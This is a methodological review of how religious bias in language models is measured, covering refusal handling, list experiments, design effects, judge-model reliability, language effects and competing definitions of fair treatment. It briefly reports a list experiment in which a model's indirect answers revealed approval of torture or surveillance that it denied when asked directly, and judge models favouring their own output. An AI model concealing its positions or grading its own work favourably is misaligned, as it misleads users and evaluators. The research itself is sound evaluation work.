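| Mean if every refusal counts as 5 | 3.2 | 4.1 |

Dropping the refusals makes religion B look 0.5 points more popular than religion A, although the model's underlying ratings of the two are the same. A tester who sees only the answers can't know this. The last two rows show that the mean for religion B could be between 2.9 and 4.1. Religion A's mean of 3.2 lies within that range, so the data do not show which religion the model rates higher. On a five-point scale, the width of the range is four times the refusal rate, so a refusal rate of 5% gives a range only 0.2 points wide.

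The same problem arises when a tester divides the probabilities of the answer letters by their sum, because this ignores any probability of a refusal. ADL's averages also left out the 26% of replies in which Llama gave no usable answer. It is safest to report the refusal rate for each religion next to its average, with the range.

### Remedies and their limits

Balanced items are the most useful remedy for acquiescence, as long as the criticisms are about as strong as the compliments. They are hard to write because adding "not" to "Most Mormons are honest" tests whether the model handles negation, and replacing "honest" with "crooked" may trigger the model's training against slurs. Meyer and colleagues suggest keeping the statements and reversing the answer scale for half of them, so that 1 means "strongly agree" on some items and "strongly disagree" on others. Nobody has tested this yet.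 Reversing the scale for every item did not help, because a preference for high numbers then pushes all the scores in the opposite direction.

Rotating the options controls for preferences for a position or a label. With four options, a tester can use four versions so that each answer appears once in each position. A rating scale makes little sense when scrambled, so the tester should reverse it in half of the requests, as *Beyond Marginal Distributions* did. Repeating the same version many times is no substitute. In an analysis that Didenko and colleagues cite, going from 1 to 20 repeats raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365. Telling a model that the options are in random order doesn't remove these preferences either.

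Another option is to avoid fixed answers. In Huang's study, models also stated their decisions in free text, and a separate model recorded which side they had taken. Judge models from two families agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored, and the results were close to the ratings that the same models gave on a numerical scale. This works well when a model takes a side, but a model asked what it thinks of Muslims may give a polite paragraph that takes no side.

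List experiments try to get around a model's caution by hiding the sensitive question. Respondents see a list of statements and report only how many they agree with. A random half see one extra, sensitive statement, and the difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share who agree with it. In *Hidden Topics*, Chupilkin (2026) tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5, with 100 replies for each list. The basic list had two true statements, such as "Dolphins are mammals", and two false ones, such as "The Earth is flat". The extra statement was that torture, mass surveillance, discrimination or a first nuclear strike "can sometimes be justified".

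All three models' counts rose when the list included mass surveillance. Sonnet's and Gemini's also rose for the other three topics, but Sonnet never approved of any of the four when Chupilkin asked directly. GPT-5 answered much the same with either method. Adding another false statement, that the Sun rises in the West, did not change the counts, so the models were not simply giving higher numbers for longer lists.

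The extra statement could be "Jehovah's Witnesses are trustworthy" in one list and "Methodists are trustworthy" in another. If the average counts were 2.35 and 2.80 and the basic list averaged 2.00, the model would agree with the statement about Witnesses 35% of the time and the one about Methodists 80% of the time. The basic list's average cancels out of the 45-point gap. With 100 replies for each list, the gap's margin of error would be about 12 points.

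Chupilkin's version does not hide the sensitive answer well. Two of the four basic statements are obviously true, so a count of 3 reveals that the respondent agrees with the extra one. Surveys of people avoid this by using basic statements on which respondents differ. A capable model could notice the pattern and answer as carefully as it would a direct question, so finding no gap between religions would be weak evidence that the model rates them equally. Finding a gap would be more informative, but Chupilkin advises against reading such results as a model's true beliefs and recommends asking the direct question as well.

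## How certain a measured gap is: prompts, languages and judges

The 12-point margin of error in the list-experiment example covers only the randomness in a model's replies. The gap might also change if the tester used other statements, another language or the next version of the model. Pollsters have the same problem. They use the term total survey error for everything that can make a poll's result wrong, and the random draw of respondents is only one part of it.

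*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) adapts this idea to tests of language models under the name total evaluation error. The table applies it to religious bias.

| Source of error | In a poll | In a test of how a model treats religions |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Which people the pollster reached | Which requests or statements the tester chose |
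| Wording | How the pollster phrased the question | How the tester phrased the request |
| Language | Which translation respondents saw | Which language the request was in |
| Version | When the interviews took place | Which model version and settings the tester used |
| Scoring | Who coded the open-ended answers | Which person or judge model scored the replies |

According to Messing, testers who report a margin of error at all usually count only the variation between repeated runs at the same settings. In Messing's examples on safety and political ideology, standard errors that left out the effects of wording and judges were 53% to 70% too small. More data can make the problem worse, because the margin of error narrows around the result for the one judge and wording used. In Messing's analysis of votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' replies, a 95%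 interval based on 2,000 votes with a single judge and wording contained the average over all judges and wordings only 78% of the time.

### Why 8,600 answers can be worth about 95

A pollster who interviews 100 people in each of 86 villages learns less about a country than one who interviews 8,600 people scattered across it, because neighbours tend to resemble each other. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of interviews per village and r is the share of the variance that lies between villages. Dividing the number of interviews by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

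Repeated answers to one statement resemble each other even more than neighbours do. ADL collected 8,600 answers from each model, 100 to each of 86 statements, but does not explain how the runs with named users fit into that total. If r is 0.9, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.9 = 90.1, and the effective sample is 8,600/90.1, or about 95.

ADL did not publish r, but 0.9 is plausible. It reports an average standard deviation of about 0.15 points on its four-point scale when the user gave no name. If that is the spread of repeated answers to one statement, a standard deviation of about 0.45 points among the averages for different statements would give r = 0.9. The next table shows that the repeats add little.

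| Answers per statement | Total answers | Design effect | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 | 1 | 86 |
| 10 | 860 | 9.1 | 94.5 |
| 100 | 8,600 | 90.1 | 95.4 |
| 1,000 | 86,000 | 900.1 | 95.5 |

With these figures, a tester who treated the 8,600 answers as independent would report a margin of error of about 0.01 points, when the correct margin is about 0.10. Adding new statements would reduce the correct margin much faster than adding repeats.

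This calculation applies when the tester wants to generalise to other statements of the same kind. Someone who only wants to know how a model answers these 86 statements can rely on the repeats. The loss is also smaller when a tester uses the same statements for two religions, because differences between easy and hard statements cancel. The uncertainty then depends on how much the gap varies from statement to statement. ADL's comparison of bias against Jews with bias against Israel used different statements for each, so those differences don't cancel.

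*FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen and colleagues, 2026) avoids the mistake. It scored five models' advice on 555 dilemmas from eight traditions, from −1 to +1, by how well the advice followed the user's own tradition. It calculated its intervals by resampling whole dilemmas, not single replies. When the models did not know the user's religion, 1,080 conversations about Protestant dilemmas averaged +0.05. The margin of error was wide, at 0.16 points, because the conversations came from only 36 dilemmas. Sunni Islam averaged −0.05, with a margin of 0.09, so these results cannot show which of the two the models served better. Buddhism, at +0.49, was clearly ahead of both. But each tradition has its own dilemmas, and the margins of error do not show whether the Buddhist ones were simply easier.

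### What a perfectly even-handed model would score

Some measures of bias are above zero even when a model is unbiased. One is Asymmetry, the average absolute gap between support for joining and for leaving a religion in the conversion study by Israelsen and colleagues. Taking absolute values removes the minus signs, so random differences in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling.

To estimate this noise floor, suppose an even-handed model's scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.8 points on the seven-point scale. Each joining average and each leaving average comes from 13 replies.

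- Each average has a standard error of 0.8/√13, or 0.22.
- The difference between the two has a standard error of 0.22 × √2, or 0.31.
- The expected absolute value of a normally distributed error is 0.80 times its standard error, which gives 0.25.

The model would therefore get an Asymmetry of about 0.25 without favouring any religion. The same noise would give it a Dispersion (how far individual religions lie from a model's average) of about 0.34. A model whose scores varied twice as much would have an Asymmetry of about 0.50 and look more biased, though it would be equally fair.

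The 0.8 is an assumption. Israelsen and colleagues report that scores varied little between runs, so the true floor may be lower. They could find it by randomly shuffling a model's 182 scores among the pairs of religions, recalculating Asymmetry each time, and reporting how far the real Asymmetry lies above the shuffled values. Directional preference has no such floor, because it keeps the sign and random differences cancel when averaged over the models.

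### Judge models as survey coders

Pollsters who ask open-ended questions employ coders to categorize or score each answer, and they check the work by having a second coder score some of the same answers. A judge model does the same job as a coder and needs the same check. An error that is the same for every reply cancels when religions are compared, but a judge that scores only the replies about Catholicism half a point too high creates a false gap.

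Israelsen and colleagues compared six models as possible judges and chose GPT 5.4, which did best overall on self-consistency and agreement with the other models. Six people then scored 28 replies, four for each of the judge's seven ratings. They agreed closely with one another (intraclass correlation 0.96, where 1 is perfect agreement). GPT 5.4's ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with their consensus, and 88% of the paired ratings were within one point of each other.

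These are good results, but they do not show whether the judge treats religions equally. A sample with equal numbers of every rating contains many extreme replies, which are easy to agree on. The raters also seem to have come from the research group, and 28 replies are far too few to check the judge separately for each of 14 religions.

The check did find a bias of 0.8 points on replies from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but its direction is unclear. Israelsen and colleagues write that GPT 5.4 rated these replies as more encouraging than people did. Their explanation implies the reverse, because Gemini often suggested combining two faiths, which people rated as strong encouragement to convert and GPT 5.4 rated as discouragement. Either way, a judge's ratings can differ from people's on one type of reply and match them on the rest. If models suggest combining faiths more often for Baha'i or Buddhism than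 for Islam, this difference would appear as a gap between religions.

GPT 5.4 was also one of the 20 models under test, so it scored its own replies. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that judges favour their own output even when they score it against fixed criteria, and that on medical and coding tasks the preference grows with the length of the reply. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. Judges often preferred that answer too, apparently because they were unsure which was right. This uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average.

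The evidence on religion suggests that judges favor their own advice only slightly. Kadous and colleagues had Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 score every conversation in *FaithfulBench*, where Gemini was also one of the models giving advice. When the models did not know the user's religion, Gemini scored its own advice 0.03 points higher than Opus did. But it also scored advice from Inkling, a Thinking Machines model, 0.04 points higher than Opus did, so the 0.03-point gap may reflect little or no self-preference.

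The two judges differed more over religions. When the models had a one-page guide to the user's tradition and Gemini was the judge, the average score for Buddhism, Taoism and secular philosophy was 0.17 points higher than the average for Catholicism and Sunni Islam. With Opus as judge, the gap was 0.12. Changing the judge reduced the gap by almost a third, even though the judges' scores correlated at 0.83 overall. Nobody knows which judge was more accurate, because no people scored these conversations.

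Using several judges reduces only the errors that they do not share. On a safety benchmark that Messing analysed, the choice among three judges accounted for 44% of the variance in the result and prompt wording for less than 0.5%, so averaging over more judges was the best way to reduce the error. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), however, a majority vote among judges improved accuracy little because they tended to make the same mistakes. Even a strong judge changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the researchers reversed the order of the two answers it was comparing.

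Judges may also be less reliable outside English. Atif and colleagues had people check 10% of the scores in their test of Islamic rulings, and the human annotators agreed more closely in English than in Arabic. *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering* (2026) checked a judge on 200 answers, half in Arabic and half in English, and the judge agreed with people 79% of the time. A judge can't be shown to be more accurate than the human scores used to check it, and here the people agreed with each other only moderately, with a kappa of 0.51, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

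### Rewording the request

Israelsen and colleagues also tested whether their results depended on the wording. The simulated user had either "decided" to convert or only felt drawn to the new religion, and had either followed the old one for life or never made it central. In some versions, the user also had a supportive family. Three models answered each version three times, and two judges scored the replies. The scores changed, but the religions' positions relative to one another stayed roughly the same.

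This test covered only Catholicism, Judaism, atheism and Jehovah's Witnesses. Catholicism and the Witnesses are at opposite ends of the ranking, so modest shifts are unlikely to change their order. The gap between joining and leaving is small for religions near the middle, such as Hinduism and Buddhism, so a shift of the same size could reverse it.

### Changing the language

The choice of language can matter much more. Hossain and colleagues asked models which religion each norm in their BRAND dataset belonged to, using the same norms in English and Bengali. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of their five models, leaving out Gemini and Mistral because of the apparent copying error in their English results.

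| Model and language | Islam | Hinduism | Christianity | Buddhism | Islam minus Buddhism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, Bengali | 98.7 | 72.9 | 58.6 | 48.3 | 50.4 |
| Llama 3, English | 96.1 | 84.6 | 73.6 | 75.8 | 20.3 |
| Qwen 3, Bengali | 92.1 | 81.1 | 69.5 | 60.5 | 31.6 |
| Qwen 3, English | 92.6 | 80.6 | 80.3 | 74.9 | 17.7 |
| Gemma 3, Bengali | 98.9 | 59.3 | 50.2 | 40.8 | 58.1 |
| Gemma 3, English | 85.0 | 71.0 | 94.2 | 63.6 | 21.4 |

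The gap between Islam and Buddhism is much larger in Bengali than in English for all three models. For Gemma, the best-served religion is Islam in Bengali and Christianity in English. Similarly, when Gemma wrongly tied a norm shared by several religions to a single religion, it usually chose Islam in Bengali, but in English it chose Christianity 72% of the time and Islam only 12%. An audit of Gemma in English alone would therefore report the opposite preference from an audit in Bengali alone.

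Hossain and colleagues suggest that Bengali training text contains much more about Islam than about Christianity or Buddhism. Part of the difference could also come from translation, since an item's meaning may change between languages. Sun (2026), in *From Language to Country to Valence*, avoids translated items by using 12,000 Reddit posts originally written in English, Spanish, French or German. In every language, six models showed a larger imbalance in their choices for religion than for gender or race, and the imbalance for religion was highest in German. However, the German posts differ from the English ones in content as well as language, so this design cannot fully separate the effects of language and content.

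*MIRAGE* (2026), a test of anti-Muslim bias, puts the same matched requests to models in several Arabic dialects. A bias that appears in every dialect probably belongs to the model, while one that appears in a single dialect probably comes from the training text in that dialect. Israelsen and colleagues tested only in English, so nobody knows whether the models they tested also favour Catholicism in Hindi or Arabic.

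### Many comparisons at once

An audit of 14 religions and 20 models produces 280 gaps. If every model treated every religion equally, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would still flag about 14 of these gaps. A tester who reported only the flagged gaps would seem to have found a lot of bias.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, so each gap would need a p-value below 0.05/280, or about 0.0002. Holm's method gives the same protection but is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/280, the next smallest with 0.05/279, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that is not below its threshold. Both methods make real but modest gaps harder to detect, which is a good reason to choose a few important comparisons in advance.

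*Safety Alignment Illusion* (2026) compared the bias of six open models in six languages, using Holm's method to correct for the 15 comparisons between pairs of languages. English prompts produced significantly less bias than prompts in each of the five Indian languages, including Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The study measured bias of all kinds, not only religious bias, and the overall effect of language was small, at 0.074 on a scale from 0 to 1. Correcting for many comparisons reduces false alarms, but it does not show that a gap is large enough to matter.

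*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested 64 concepts in loan decisions, using three languages. After correction, six biases remained significant in English, including a preference for Muslim over Jewish applicants, and one remained significant in Arabic. These counts don't show that the model is more biased in English, because a bias can be significant in one language and not in another without any real difference between them. Suppose the gap is 10 points in English and 7 in Arabic, each with a margin of error of 8. Only the English gap is significant, but the difference between the two gaps is 3 points with a margin of error of about 11, so that difference is not significant.

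Some results remain significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. All 20 models in the conversion study encouraged joining Catholicism more than leaving it. If each model were equally likely to lean either way, the chance that all 20 leaned the same way would be about 1 in 524,000, or 1 in 37,000 after allowing for 14 religions. But this calculation treats the models as independent, and one judge, GPT 5.4, scored them all. If GPT 5.4 tends to score replies about joining Catholicism as more encouraging than they are, all 20 models would appear to share the preference. A second judge could score all 3,640 replies for less than $100 at the prices Kadous and colleagues paid.

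## What equal treatment of religions would mean

A difference in how a model treats two religions can be fair even if it persists with a second judge, a new wording and another language. Israelsen and colleagues found that models encouraged some conversions more than the reverse conversions, which they call an asymmetry. This is a bias only if there is no good reason for it, and people disagree about what a good reason is. Some think a model should give the same reply whatever the religion, while others accept a different reply when a relevant fact differs. Some judge a reply by whether it describes a religion as its members would, and others by what users or the public expect.

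The differences become clear when a user who feels drawn to a new religion asks a model for its thoughts. The religion may discourage converts, as Orthodox Judaism traditionally does, or its former members may accuse it of being harsh to people who leave, as many former Jehovah's Witnesses do. About 35% of American adults have changed their religious affiliation since childhood, according to a Pew figure that Israelsen and colleagues cite.

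### The same reply whatever the religion

The argument for identical replies is that a program that talks to millions of people should not rank their religions. Israelsen and colleagues come close to this view. They take no position on whether a model should support conversions. They consider a model coherent whether it questions every change of religion and urges reflection or affirms every change out of respect for the user's autonomy. They are concerned about models that support leaving one religion but not another.

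They also write that nobody yet knows what ideal behaviour would look like, but that current behaviour is clearly "unsatisfactory". Their standard for that judgment seems to be consistency. Deseret News reported the findings as "systematic religious bias", a conclusion the paper avoids.

Giving the same reply about every religion can mislead users. "Attend a few services and see how you feel" is reasonable advice for someone drawn to Methodism. Someone drawn to Orthodox Judaism also needs to know that a rabbi may turn them away at first and that conversion often takes a year or more. Someone drawn to the Druze faith needs to know that it does not accept converts.

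The conversion study's measures give the best score to a model that replies identically about every religion. Suppose a model's replies about conversion all score a neutral 4, except that its replies to people who want to join the Witnesses score 2, because it warns them about the consequences of leaving. For the Witnesses, the average is 2 for joining and 4 for leaving, a difference of 2. For each of the other 13 religions, one of the 13 replies about leaving scores 2, so the average for leaving is 3.85 and the difference is 0.15. The model's Asymmetry is (2 + 13 × 0.15)/14, or about 0.29. A model whose replies all scored 4 would have an Asymmetry of 0, so a single justified warning would look like a small bias.

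### The same reply unless a relevant fact differs

Most people would accept that a model may mention a fact that is relevant to the user's decision. Israelsen and colleagues agree that such facts can explain an asymmetry.

The difficulty is applying the same test to every religion. GPT 5.4 told a Protestant drawn to Jehovah's Witnesses to read the Witnesses' own material, mainstream Christian critiques, academic overviews and testimonies from former members, and not to commit quickly. It told a Protestant drawn to Orthodox Christianity to attend services, speak to a priest and read two books by the same Orthodox bishop. It offered the second person a list of Protestant objections to Orthodoxy as an optional extra, but did not mention former members. The judge model scored the reply about the Witnesses 2 and the reply about Orthodoxy 5.

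The treatment would be unequal even if every sentence in both replies were true, because the model scrutinized one religion and gave an introduction to the other. Although the answers would differ between religions, a fairer rule would be to cover the same questions each time: what joining requires, what membership demands, what happens to people who leave, and who could give the user a different view.

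### The replies about Jehovah's Witnesses

The judge gave its lowest score, 1, to four of the 28 replies that people also scored. All four were about joining the Witnesses and came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, even though that model had low Dispersion.

In all four replies, Claude mentioned the shunning of people who leave and failed predictions about 1914, 1925 and 1975. It told an agnostic that the Witnesses' refusal of blood transfusions had caused deaths. It told a Jewish user that the organisation had "serious documented problems" and would see the user's Jewish background as "essentially worthless". Other models were milder. Gemini 3.1 Pro advised a Baha'i to read the Witnesses' literature and attend a meeting, and scored 3.

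The case for Claude's warning is that the user asked for its thoughts on a decision that is hard to reverse. Someone who hears about shunning can still join, but someone who finds out after baptism may have to choose between their beliefs and their family. Non-religious organisations take this risk seriously. Humanists UK, for example, runs Faith to Faithless, a programme for people who leave high-control religious groups.

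Jehovah's Witnesses would dispute much of the reply. They teach that Christ began to rule invisibly in heaven in 1914, so they don't regard that date as a failure, though they acknowledge that they were wrong about some other dates. They base their refusal of blood on the Bible's command to abstain from it, and accept other medical treatment. They describe exclusion as a biblical measure meant to protect the congregation and encourage the person to return. They state on their official website that they do not shun members who simply drift away, and that normal family ties continue within a household, but they treat a baptised member who formally resigns much like one the congregation has expelled. Candidates for baptism usually study for months and review the group's teachings with elders, so few people join on impulse.

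Witnesses also have reason to fear being seen as a dangerous group. Russia banned their organisation as extremist in 2017 and has imprisoned members for practising their faith.

Some of Claude's statements are much easier to defend than others. Shunning and the expectations about 1975 are documented, but Claude gave no evidence that members would see the user as "essentially worthless." Its appeal to former members is also questionable, because people who left unhappily may not be typical. The British sociologist Bryan Wilson argued that scholars should treat such accounts with caution, while others think former members are best placed to describe what people lose by leaving.

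A warning about shunning seems justified if the model also reports how Jehovah's Witnesses explain the practice and gives similar warnings about other groups. The Amish also shun baptised members who leave, but have a much gentler public image. A model that warns about shunning by Witnesses but not by the Amish is responding to reputation at least as much as to the facts.

### Accuracy by each tradition's own account

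Several religious scholars want models to describe each religion as its members know it. Paul Martens, who directs an ethics centre at Baptist-affiliated Baylor University, told Deseret News that the consortium behind the conversion study tests whether AI reflects "the lived traditions that we represent". David Wingate said the group is asking leaders of different religions what each wants AI to get right. Rabbi Daniel Feldman of Yeshiva University cited a common mistake, the belief that a rabbi's blessing makes food kosher.

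The need can be greater for a minority within a religion. In *Is AI really neutral about religion?* (Brown, 2026), Raza Merchant, who founded the Shia chatbot hyder.ai, argues that general models have plenty of information about Islam but often lack the context to answer a Shia Muslim accurately. Hyder.ai is supposed to tell users when Shia scholars disagree and to avoid presenting one ruling as binding on everyone.

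This standard would improve Claude's statement about 1914, but it works less well for describing the costs of leaving. If only current leaders decide what is accurate, a model might describe shunning as loving discipline and leave out how it feels to lose a parent. Former members have lived the tradition too. Christopher Helland, a sociologist of religion at Dalhousie University, raises a related question about chatbots that faith groups build for themselves, since a group that trains a model to represent its religion also shapes how users understand that religion. Atheists have the opposite problem, because nobody can give an official account of atheism.

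When members of a religion disagree, their disagreement may be the most important thing to tell the user. Many Orthodox rabbis do not recognise Reform conversions, so a convert could be considered Jewish in one synagogue but not in another. A reply that gave only one movement's view could be accurate by that movement's standard and still lead the user into a serious mistake.

### What users or the public expect

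Wingate and colleagues used a survey of Americans' expectations to decide when an answer should mention religion. Public expectations are a reasonable guide to which topics an answer should cover. If most people think advice on converting should mention the effect on the user's family, a model that never mentions it is probably leaving out something useful.

Public expectations are a poor guide to how favourable a model's reply should be. A public that distrusts a small religion would expect a warning about it, and a model that followed this expectation would treat the religion less favourably because it is unpopular. The public also differs from the people who use chatbots. ChatGPT users ask about Islam more than any other religion, but only about 1% of American adults are Muslim.

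The user's expectations raise other problems. Someone drawn to the Jehovah's Witnesses may hope for encouragement, but a model that always gave it would be flattering them. Wingate has suggested testing whether a model that knows a user is Buddhist would help them "be the best Buddhist you can be". That is a sensible goal for a settled believer, but it does not show how to treat someone choosing between two religions.

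### Separating relevant facts from prejudice

A researcher can test whether the reasons a model gives explain why it answers differently about different religions. Before collecting any replies, the researcher writes down which facts would justify a different answer. For Jehovah's Witnesses, these might be that members limit contact with people who leave, refuse blood transfusions and spend time preaching. The researcher then states these facts in the request and checks whether the name of the religion still changes the answer. Pew's three versions of the marriage question worked in a similar way.

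The table shows invented scores on the conversion study's seven-point scale for users who want to join a group.

| Group in the request | No facts stated | Three facts stated |
|---|---|---|
| An unnamed Christian group | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Jehovah's Witnesses | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Gap | 3.0 | 1.0 |

Stating the facts lowers the unnamed group's score by 1.5 points, so the model treats them as reasons for caution. Stating them changes the Witnesses' score much less, presumably because the model already associates them with the Witnesses. When both requests contain the same facts, about two-thirds of the original gap disappears, and the remaining one-point difference comes from the name.

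That remainder could be prejudice, or it could reflect relevant facts that the researcher left out, such as the predictions about 1975. The researcher could run a second round with a longer list, but should decide in advance when to stop. Otherwise, the model's defenders could keep adding facts indefinitely, and its critics could refuse to accept any.

The choice of facts can be prejudiced. A list of only the drawbacks of membership would make almost any religion look bad, and would omit benefits such as the strong community and serious Bible study that GPT 5.4 credited to the Witnesses. Current members, former members and people with no connection to the religion could each propose facts, and the researcher could keep those that all three groups accept as true. The request should also state the facts neutrally, because a user who lists only drawbacks sounds worried, and a model may respond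 to the worry.

The last check is to mention the same fact about other religions for which it is true. If mentioning shunning lowers the score by 1.5 points for the Witnesses and by 0.2 for the Amish, shunning alone does not explain the larger drop.

### What developers' rules say

OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents on how their models should behave hardly mention religion, so the rules that apply to a conversion request are mostly general ones.

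In 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* presented the first version of the Model Spec, which included the instructions "assume an objective point of view" and "don't try to change anyone's mind". The February 2025 version included a rule on fairness, with an example that follows the relevant-fact standard. Answers to questions about wearing religious garments at work should be consistent across religions unless particular policies or practices call for a distinction. OpenAI has since revised the document several times. According to its *Model Release Notes*, an update in August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which would matter when a user mistakenly believes that the Druze accept converts.

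Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) lists "equal and fair treatment of all individuals" among the values that Claude must weigh. Anthropic wants Claude to offer balanced perspectives and be wary of promoting its own views, partly because nudging so many people at once could have an outsized effect on society. But it also wants Claude to volunteer information that a user would want and to tell people things they may not wish to hear. When someone makes a risky personal choice, Claude may express concern but should respect the decision. The document could therefore be used either to defend or to criticize Claude's replies about the Witnesses.

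In an example from Anthropic, Claude may explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works, because the context makes it clear that Claude is answering within the practice of tarot. It should take more care where an answer could cause harm, as with alternative medicine. By analogy, Claude could explain Jehovah's Witnesses' teaching on blood in their own terms, but mention the medical risk of refusing transfusions to someone thinking of joining. Balance is also only a default, which companies that build products on Claude can turn off, for example for debate practice.

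OpenAI tests whether its models follow the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts covering 225 rules, fewer than three per rule on average. GPT-5 Thinking grades each reply from 1 to 7, and a 6 or 7 counts as compliant. GPT-5.4 Thinking complied 87% of the time. Guo and Wolfe describe no comparison between religions, and their method could easily miss an asymmetry because GPT-5 Thinking grades each reply separately. It could accept both GPT-5.4's cautious reply about the Witnesses and its friendlier reply about Orthodoxy without detecting the difference.

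Anthropic has published a test of political even-handedness that gives Claude matched requests from opposing sides and compares the replies. A developer could adapt this to religion by having a grader read both replies together and decide whether they raise the same questions about each faith.

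## How existing evaluations meet the survey standards, and what a sound audit needs

The table compares eight evaluations with the standards of survey research. ADL ran two of them, the 2025 survey on antisemitism and the 2026 AI Index. The others are the conversion study by Israelsen and colleagues, the omission study by Wingate and colleagues, the study of emotions by Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, the BRAND norms by Hossain and colleagues, the sermon experiment by Joshua Tom and co-authors, and the religion questions in BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotypes. The entries for the AI Index and the sermon experiment are based on ADL's press release and a CSDE notice, respectively, which give few details. A dash means the standard does not apply.

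| Evaluation | Construct stated | Religions covered | Same items for each religion | Item equivalence tested | Items balanced or options rotated | Refusals | Human validation | Independent sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antisemitism survey | Yes, but one score mixes prejudice and factual error | Jews only | – | – | Some items reversed; rotation not reported | Counted, but left out of averages | Not reported | 86 statements |
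| AI Index | Yes | Jews only | – | – | Not in press release | Not in press release | People and AI scored replies; agreement not in press release | 37 sub-topics; number of prompts not in press release |
| Conversion | Yes | 14 | Yes | Not reported | Both directions of each conversion | Not reported | Six people scored 28 replies | One question, 182 pairs |
| Omission | Yes | None separately | – | – | – | Not reported | People rated the questions; no check of the judge reported | 150 questions |
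| Emotions | Yes | 6, plus non-religious | Yes | Not reported | Three wordings, no fixed options | Compared by religion | Not reported | 7,586 situations |
| BRAND | Yes | 4 | Only for shared norms | Not reported | Rotation not reported | Not reported | Two experts checked the norms | 2,417 norms |
| Sermons | Yes | At least 3 | Yes | Not in notice | Not in notice | Not in notice | Not in notice | Not in notice |
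| BBQ, religion | Yes | Several, in pairs | No | No | Both | "Unknown" is an answer option | Crowd workers checked the questions | At most 150 scenes |

### Different constructs, different favourites

Studies have reached different conclusions about which religion models favour. Models encouraged conversion to Catholicism most, but treated Islam as the default religion when they answered in Bengali. Khan and colleagues list one study in which models drew mostly on Judaism, Christianity and Islam when they responded to moral dilemmas, and another in which models simulated debates between believers and Christianity usually won, whatever the language. But Hossain and colleagues, describing what seems to be the same debate experiment, report that Christianity won in English and Russian and Islam won in Arabic.

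Most of these results can be true at the same time. A model may answer questions about Islamic rules most accurately and still give the warmest encouragement to would-be Catholics, because knowledge and encouragement are different constructs. A reader should therefore ask what a study measured before asking which religion scored highest.

People also disagree about the construct when a study covers only one group. ADL counts the vilification of Zionism as antisemitism. Fortune's *Campus antisemitism really was that bad and it peaked in 2024* (2026), which concerns incidents at universities, reports that some Jews are among the critics of Zionism and of ADL itself. Aryeh Tuchman, a former leader of ADL's Center on Extremism, said many people would disagree with ADL's approach. The AI Index at least separates anti-Jewish from anti-Zionist content, so a reader who rejects ADL's definition can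 look at the anti-Jewish results alone.

### The test that is missing

Apart from the sermon study, whose notice gives few details, no evaluation that compares religions reports testing whether its items work the same way for each religion. The BRAND results show why this testing matters. The table shows the percentage of norms that Alibaba's Qwen 3 matched to the right religion in English, split by whether the religion expects the practice, merely permits it ("normal") or forbids it ("taboo").

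| Norms | Hinduism | Christianity | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 84.9 | 83.5 | +1.4 |
| Expected | 80.4 | 88.4 | −8.0 |
| Taboo | 74.2 | 52.8 | +21.4 |
| All | 80.6 | 80.3 | +0.3 |

Overall, Qwen seems to know Hinduism and Christianity equally well. But it was much better at recognising Hindu taboos than Christian ones, and worse at recognising Hindu duties. The margins of error for these two gaps are about 15 and 7 points, so both are unlikely to be due to chance. The overall figure also depends on the mix of norms, which differs between religions. Duties make up 77% of the norms specific to Islam but only 44% of those specific to Christianity.

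This check isn't possible in the conversion study because its main design has only one question. In the study of emotions, every character faced the same 7,586 situations, so the researchers could use their existing data to test whether a gap between religions is the same for bereavements, betrayals and good news.

ADL reported that most models became much more biased when the user gave a male name, but it used only three, David, Abed and Eric, which is too few to show whether the result holds for male names in general.

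### Which conclusions survive

The best-supported comparison between religions is the conversion study's finding that, in English, all 20 models favour Catholicism and disfavour Jehovah's Witnesses, which held up when the researchers reworded the request. The middle of the ranking is much less certain. Nine religions fell short of the agreement Israelsen and colleagues required, which they give as more than 75% of models (at least 16 of 20) in one place and two-thirds (at least 14) in another.

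Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues' finding about refusals also holds up for Llama 2 13B. Their program counted any reply that began with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I don't" as a refusal, so it would have wrongly counted "I don't feel anger, only grief". Such mistakes could hardly explain a gap of about 50 points between the refusal rates for Jewish and Catholic characters. But the largest Llama 3 model refused only 0.04% of requests with a Jewish character, so the finding should not be extended to newer models.

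In BRAND, Gemma, Llama 3 and Qwen all tended to treat Islam as the default in Bengali. Llama 3 tied 24% of the shared norms to a single religion and chose Islam in 76% of those cases. Qwen tied 38% to a single religion and chose Islam in 57% of those cases. An even spread across the four religions would give Islam 25%. Hossain and colleagues do not report rotating the list of religions, so a preference for one position in the list may have contributed. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Gemma's default changed from Islam to Christianity when the language changed to English.

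The antisemitism survey supports the claim that Llama did worse than the other three models on the Holocaust, even though its averages leave out refusals. Even if every refusal had earned the best score, 4, Llama would have had to refuse 71% of the Holocaust statements to raise its average from 3.3 to the 3.8 that most models reached, and it refused 26% of statements overall. The claims about bias against Israel are weaker because Claude refused several statements outright, all of them about Israel or the war in Gaza, so its averages there cover fewer questions than those of other models. Neither ADL study compares religions.

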